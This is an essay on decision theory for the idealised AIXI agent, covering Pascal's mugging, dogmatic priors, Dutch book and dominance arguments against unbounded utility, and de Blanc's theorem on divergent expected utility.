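A common defence of AIXI is that it would learn from broken promises. If it pays and the next reward is less than 1, this rules out every program that guaranteed a reward of 1 from that step on. The mugger can always say that the next payment will be the one that works, and a program that waits for the nth payment still fits the record. But for most n, such a program takes at least about log₂ n more bits to specify, so p falls at least roughly in proportion to 1/n, and the agent eventually refuses to pay on most occasions.

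This defence is weaker when the payoff comes late, because the agent sees no failure until the payoff is due. Discounting limits the delay. At γ = 0.99, a promised payoff that starts 390 or more steps ahead isn't worth a reward of 1 now even if it is certain, so the agent responds only to promises it can check fairly soon. At γ = 1 − 10^−9, the limit is about 20 billion steps, so the mugger's promise can go untested for a very long time.

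Ebtekar and Cohen, drawing on earlier work by Cohen and Hutter, point out that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's confidence that *all* its future rewards will be non-negative can grow more slowly than any computable function. Its confidence about the near future typically builds up much sooner.

Threats are harder to learn about than promises, because an agent that pays to avoid a punishment never finds out what would have happened if it had refused. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a closely parallel result, that AIXI becomes certain in the long run that it won't die on the course of action it actually takes. The paper adds that AIXI may go on believing that some other action would have killed it, and that only taking the risk and surviving would change its mind.

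If the agent makes the choice only once, learning can't help. Hutter's "HeavenHell" example has two possible environments and two actions, 0 and 1. In one environment, choosing 0 at the first step brings a reward of 1 forever, and choosing 1 brings 0 forever. The other environment is the reverse. An agent that knows which environment it is in can earn the maximum reward, but an agent that doesn't know will get 0 forever in one of the two, whichever action it picks.

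Hutter responded by proposing to count the agent's wrong decisions instead of the rewards it loses, so that a disastrous first step is a single error. That seems a fair way to judge an agent that had no information to go on. But the outcome is no better, and before the first step the agent has only its prior to guide its choice between heaven and hell.

### When hell is the likely outcome

The estimate of p above assumed that the mugger's story needs a longer program than the ordinary one. But program length depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program. Switching machines changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) used the freedom to choose the machine to build the dogmatic prior.

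Their theorem states that for any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ (a weighted average of all the environments in AIXI's class) and any ε > 0, there is another universal mixture ξ′ that makes π's actions uniquely optimal. This holds after every history that is consistent with π and at which ξ gives π a value greater than ε.

The proof adds an environment, ν, that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. From the first deviation on, ν always gives a reward of 0. The new mixture ξ′ gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. Since the two make identical predictions while the agent follows π, observations don't change their relative weights, and ν keeps a share of 1/(1 + ε) of the total. Deviating earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π is worth more than ε, so the agent follows π.

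With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell. It will follow π, even if π is to do nothing, as long as it expects more than 1% of the maximum value from doing so. It might try something else only if it expects no more than that.

Like the mugger's victim, this agent gives in to a threat that never comes true. But the mugger's threat has a tiny probability and relies on the size of the stakes, whereas the dogmatic prior makes hell almost certain. Leike and Hutter assume bounded rewards and a summable discount throughout, but neither prevents the problem, because it comes from the prior's weights. A shorter horizon doesn't prevent it either, because hell begins at once and even an agent that cared only about the current step would obey.

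Only a contrived machine would make ν so simple, and nobody has shown that AIXI would behave this way on a natural one. This is hard to show because there is no agreed definition of a natural machine.

Leike and Hutter suggest extra exploration, so that the agent sometimes tries actions that look bad under its prior. This would expose an empty threat. However, Ebtekar and Cohen note that an agent certain to learn the best policy in every environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including ones it can't recover from.

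## Is there a principled reason to bound utility?

Hutter limited AIXI's rewards for convenience, to avoid convergence problems. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, give such reasons little weight, because making a theory easier to work with doesn't show what a rational agent may want. They also distrust the intuition that nobody should give up a lot for a tiny chance of something vast, because people judge large numbers badly. In one experiment, people offered no more money to save 20,000 birds than others offered to save 2,000. A better argument would show that an agent with unbounded utility does badly by its own standards.

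### Good bets that add up to a loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that look favourable one at a time but together guarantee a loss. In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee published one against agents with unbounded utility, and Lopez-Wild sets out the bets in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The stakes are in units of utility, and a bet is void in any case not listed in the table.

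| Bet | Agent loses | Agent wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first toss is heads | 3 if the first toss is tails | 1 |
| 2 | 4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 12 if it first comes on toss 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 if tails first comes on toss 2 | 32 if it first comes on toss 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 32 if tails first comes on toss 3 | 80 if it first comes on toss 4 | 1 |

The series continues forever, and every bet has an expected value of 1. But an agent that takes all the bets is certain to lose 1. For example, if tails first comes on toss 3, the agent loses 1 on bet 1, wins 32 on bet 3 and loses 32 on bet 4. The total is also −1 if tails first comes on any other toss or never comes.

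The argument assumes that the agent ranks gambles by expected utility, gives positive probability to infinitely many outcomes, and accepts every favourable bet, however many there are. It also assumes that the agent's utility has no upper limit. But *Trust in Bayes* points out that no outcome has to be infinitely good, and that utility doesn't have to be proportional to anything.

A limit on utility stops the series. Suppose no bet can pay more than 1,000. Bet 7 risks 448 on toss 6, so it has to pay more than 896 on toss 7 to be favourable. Bet 8 would then have to take that win back and pay more than 1,792 on toss 8, which is over the limit. More generally, if the running total stays within one limit after any number of bets, the expected running total approaches the expected value of the whole series, so favourable bets can't add up to a sure loss.

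In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne deny that Dutch books have any force in infinite cases, and they regard a limit on utility as an ad hoc escape. In one of their puzzles, a bank makes a man infinitely many offers between noon and one o'clock. Each time, it gives him ten numbered roubles on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered one he holds, which leaves him nine roubles richer. But at one o'clock he has nothing, because he has burned every note by then. Limiting the utility of money wouldn't help him, since more roubles would still be better at every offer, so the trouble seems to come from making infinitely many decisions.

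Russell and Isaacs's story avoids this objection. Lin, whose utility equals her money, owns a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble. It pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on toss 1, $4 if on toss 2, $8 if on toss 3, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected value, so she values the ticket above any finite sum. A stranger offers to swap it for a similar ticket, tied to a different coin, plus $100. Lin spends $50 on the trip but learns on the doorstep that the stranger's ticket has won $16. She would rather keep her own ticket than take $116, so she goes home $50 poorer. Any other result would also have been finite, so she could have worked out before leaving that she would turn back.

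Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if an agent would prefer one option to another whatever the answer to some question, it should prefer that option before it learns the answer, even if there are infinitely many possible answers. The version for finitely many answers is a standard part of decision theory, and Russell and Isaacs argue that some of the best reasons for accepting it apply just as well to the infinite version.

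### A lottery better than itself

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction without assuming that the agent has a utility function at all. He needs three properties:

- **Antisymmetry.** No option is both better and worse than another.
- **Unbounded utilities.** Starting from some baseline Z, there is an endless sequence of outcomes O₁, O₂, O₃ and so on, each more than twice as good as the last. The agent would always swap one of them for a coin toss between Z and the next, and would swap Z for a toss between Z and O₁.
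- **Dominance.** Replacing every prize in a lottery with something better makes the lottery better, even if it has infinitely many prizes.

Let L be a lottery that gives Z with probability 1/2, O₁ with probability 1/4, O₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. If we replace each prize with a coin toss between Z and the next outcome in the sequence, every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new lottery is better than L. But the new lottery gives O₁ half of Z's original probability, which is 1/4. It gives O₂ half of O₁'s, which is 1/8, and so on, leaving 1/2 for Z. These are the probabilities in L, so L is better than itself, which antisymmetry rules out.

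Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to reject unbounded utilities, although he doubts that people can simply reject a preference they have. Some commenters preferred to keep unbounded utilities and allow only lotteries in which extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. *Utility need not be bounded* takes a related approach, replacing Leonard Savage's axioms for decision theory, which imply bounded utility, with axioms that allow unbounded utility but exclude the most pathological infinite gambles. This may work for other agents, but de Blanc's theorem shows that a Solomonoff-style prior already contains troublesome gambles.

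The Russell and Isaacs principle rules out any endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last. This is weaker than requiring a bound, because it permits the preferences of someone who finds the aquarium infinitely better than the park and considers her chance of the park only to break ties. Real numbers cannot represent those preferences. But AIXI's utilities are real numbers, and for real-valued utilities, ruling out endless doubling amounts to requiring a bound.

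### A limit from finite percepts

Legg and Hutter placed the limit on reward in the agent's goal system, which permits a limit but doesn't justify one. They come closer to justifying one when they allow only finitely many percepts, on the grounds that no agent should be able to take in unlimited information in a single step. With finitely many percepts, rewards have a maximum.

Wyeth and Hutter extend this setting beyond rewards, so that AIXI maximises the expected value of any continuous utility function of its whole history of actions and percepts. A utility function is continuous if, as any history unfolds, the range of utilities still possible shrinks towards zero. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous because later rewards count for less and less. Wyeth and Hutter require continuity because without it the agent may have no best policy, even if its utility never exceeds 1.

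With finitely many possible actions and percepts, continuity implies that utility is bounded, although their definition of the agent doesn't mention a bound. Suppose a continuous utility function had no upper limit. The beginning of a history is "open" if the utilities of the histories that continue it have no upper limit. The empty beginning is open by assumption. An open beginning has only finitely many one-step extensions, and at least one must be open, because otherwise the largest of their limits would apply to every history that continues the beginning.

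Choosing an open extension at every step produces an infinite history whose beginnings are all open. This history has a finite utility, but the range of utilities possible after each beginning never narrows to that value, which contradicts continuity. The same argument rules out a utility function with no lower bound. The argument applies Kőnig's lemma, the result that an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point contains an infinite path.

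A discontinuous utility function can be unbounded, like the earlier example that counts the ones before the first zero. After a million ones, the utility could still be zero, a million or any larger number, so the range of possible utilities stays infinitely wide along the history of endless ones. De Blanc's 2009 theorem applies to this function, and every policy has an expected utility of +∞.

The argument also requires the set of possible percepts to be finite. If the first percept could be any whole number, utility could equal that number. This utility function would be continuous, because the first percept determines its value, but it would be unbounded.

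Continuity with finite percepts also has an effect much like discounting. For any amount of utility, however small, there is a step after which nothing that happens can change utility by more than that amount. This suits AIXI, but it rules out an agent that values every happy life equally, however late it comes.

### What the bound costs

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for 100 years with a probability of 0.999². Each further swap also multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

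Someone who refuses one of these swaps, however large the next payoff, is "timid". Someone who accepts them all is "reckless", and the only other option is to deny that a chain of improvements leads to something better. An expected-utility maximiser with bounded utility is timid. Suppose its utility for n lives saved is

u(n) = 1 − e^(−n/M),

where M sets the scale. At n = 10M, utility is about 0.999955, so only 0.0045% of the scale remains. The agent then gets an offer of more lives, with a 0.005% risk of losing everyone. Accepting is worth less than 0.99995 however many lives are on offer, so the agent refuses, even for 3↑↑↑↑3 of them. Raising M only moves this point further out, and it makes the agent easier to mug, because one certain life then counts for less against a vast promise.

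The bound also makes choices depend on lives the agent can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas give a general argument for this, and the same utility function illustrates it. Suppose another galaxy has a 90% chance of containing 10M happy lives and is otherwise empty. The agent can either create 10M lives here with a probability of 0.005%, in a case where the other galaxy is empty, or create a trillion times as many with a probability of 90%, in exactly the cases where the other galaxy is full. The first option adds about 0.00005 to expected utility and the second at most about 0.00004, so the agent chooses the 0.005% chance of creating fewer lives.

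Timidity can produce odd choices even between gambles with 50% odds. Suppose the utility of 10^10 years of happy life is close to the upper limit. One coin toss gives those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10^80 years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The timid agent may choose the first gamble to avoid the extra second. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower limit on utility even less plausible than an upper one, because additional years of suffering don't seem to become less bad.

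They don't conclude that utility should be unbounded. A reckless agent prefers any chance, however small, of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite payoff. It also has to violate a dominance principle, much as Lin does. These problems are serious, and an agent with AIXI's prior and unbounded computable utility has the further problem that it can't choose at all.

### Squashing the scale

Bounding an unbounded utility function changes some choices under risk, even if it preserves the ranking of sure outcomes, because those choices also depend on the gaps between utilities. For example, if f is unbounded and never negative, f/(1 + f) stays between 0 and 1 and ranks sure outcomes in the same order. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain outcome with f = 1 and a gamble with a 50% chance of f = 3 and f = 0 otherwise. Under f, the gamble has the higher expected utility, 1.5 to 1. Under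 f/(1 + f), the certain outcome is worth 0.5 and the gamble is worth half of 0.75, or 0.375, so the agent chooses the certain outcome. The only changes to a utility function that preserve every choice between gambles are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive constant.

Defenders of the bound can reply that there was no true scale to distort. In the standard theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a utility function only represents which gambles an agent prefers. Someone may therefore think that saving twice as many lives is twice as good and still have bounded utility, because of caution about risking what is already good. (Their theorem doesn't settle how to value infinite gambles. As *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* notes, it covers only finite ones.)

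This reply answers the objection that a bound must understate the value of lives. But it doesn't make the agent's choices more attractive, and refusing a 0.005% risk no matter how many lives could be gained still needs a defence.

A commenter quoted in the discussion of Christiano's post insists that "the utility function is not up for grabs", since a person may love life without limit. AIXI's designer, however, chooses its utility function and can pick a bounded one without requiring AIXI to give anything up. But if the designer's own values are unbounded, the agent will sometimes take gambles the designer would refuse, or the reverse.

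### De Blanc's other exits

De Blanc lists three ways to avoid his result besides bounding utility. The first is to let utility depend on something other than percepts. His theorem then no longer applies, and whether expected utility is finite depends on the function. He thought his proof might extend to some of these functions, and the earlier example of programs that simulate m↑↑↑m happy lives shows that expected utility still diverges if utility counts lives. The designer would also have to specify how to recognise a life inside any possible program.

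An uncomputable utility function can also avoid the divergence without being bounded. De Blanc's example sets utility equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence, which is unbounded, and he states that every policy then has a finite expected utility. This is correct for the example prior in his paper, which gives program number i a weight proportional to 2^−i. Specifying that program takes only a little more than log₂ i bits, so for any computable policy the resulting sequence has a complexity not much above log₂ i. The terms in the expected utility are therefore roughly 2^−i × log₂ i, and their sum is finite.

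The claim appears to fail for the weights 2^−K that AIXI conventionally uses. Consider the environments that output an n-bit string ending in 1, followed by zeros forever. There are 2^(n−1) of them. Specifying one takes at most about n bits for the string and K(n) bits for its length, so together they weigh at least a constant times 2^−K(n). At least half of them have a complexity of n − 2 or more, because there aren't enough shorter programs to produce them all. Up to a constant factor, expected utility is therefore at least

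Σ n × 2^−K(n), summing over all n.

This sum diverges. If n = 2^m, a program only needs to specify m, which takes at most about 2 log₂ m bits. The term for that n is then at least a constant times 2^m/m², which grows without limit. So an uncomputable utility function can fall outside de Blanc's theorem and still have an infinite expectation. This utility function would also be a strange goal, since the agent would prefer random noise to anything with a pattern.

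The remaining option is to consider fewer hypotheses. If the agent gives the true hypothesis a probability of zero, however, no evidence can ever raise it. Removing a few far-fetched hypotheses isn't enough, because de Blanc's proof shows how to build new ones from any program that halts. A computable time limit on every hypothesis would help, because the largest utilities would then grow at a computable rate and a specially designed prior could shrink faster. But the agent would be certain from the start that its world obeys the limit.

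A "leverage penalty" keeps all the hypotheses but divides the probability of any in which the agent affects N people by roughly N, which would cancel the size of the mugger's threat. A Solomonoff-style prior has no such penalty. One commenter on Christiano's post objected that if one decision could affect 3↑↑↑3 people, then 3↑↑↑3 people could also be making ordinary decisions correlated with one's own, so everyday choices would matter just as much.
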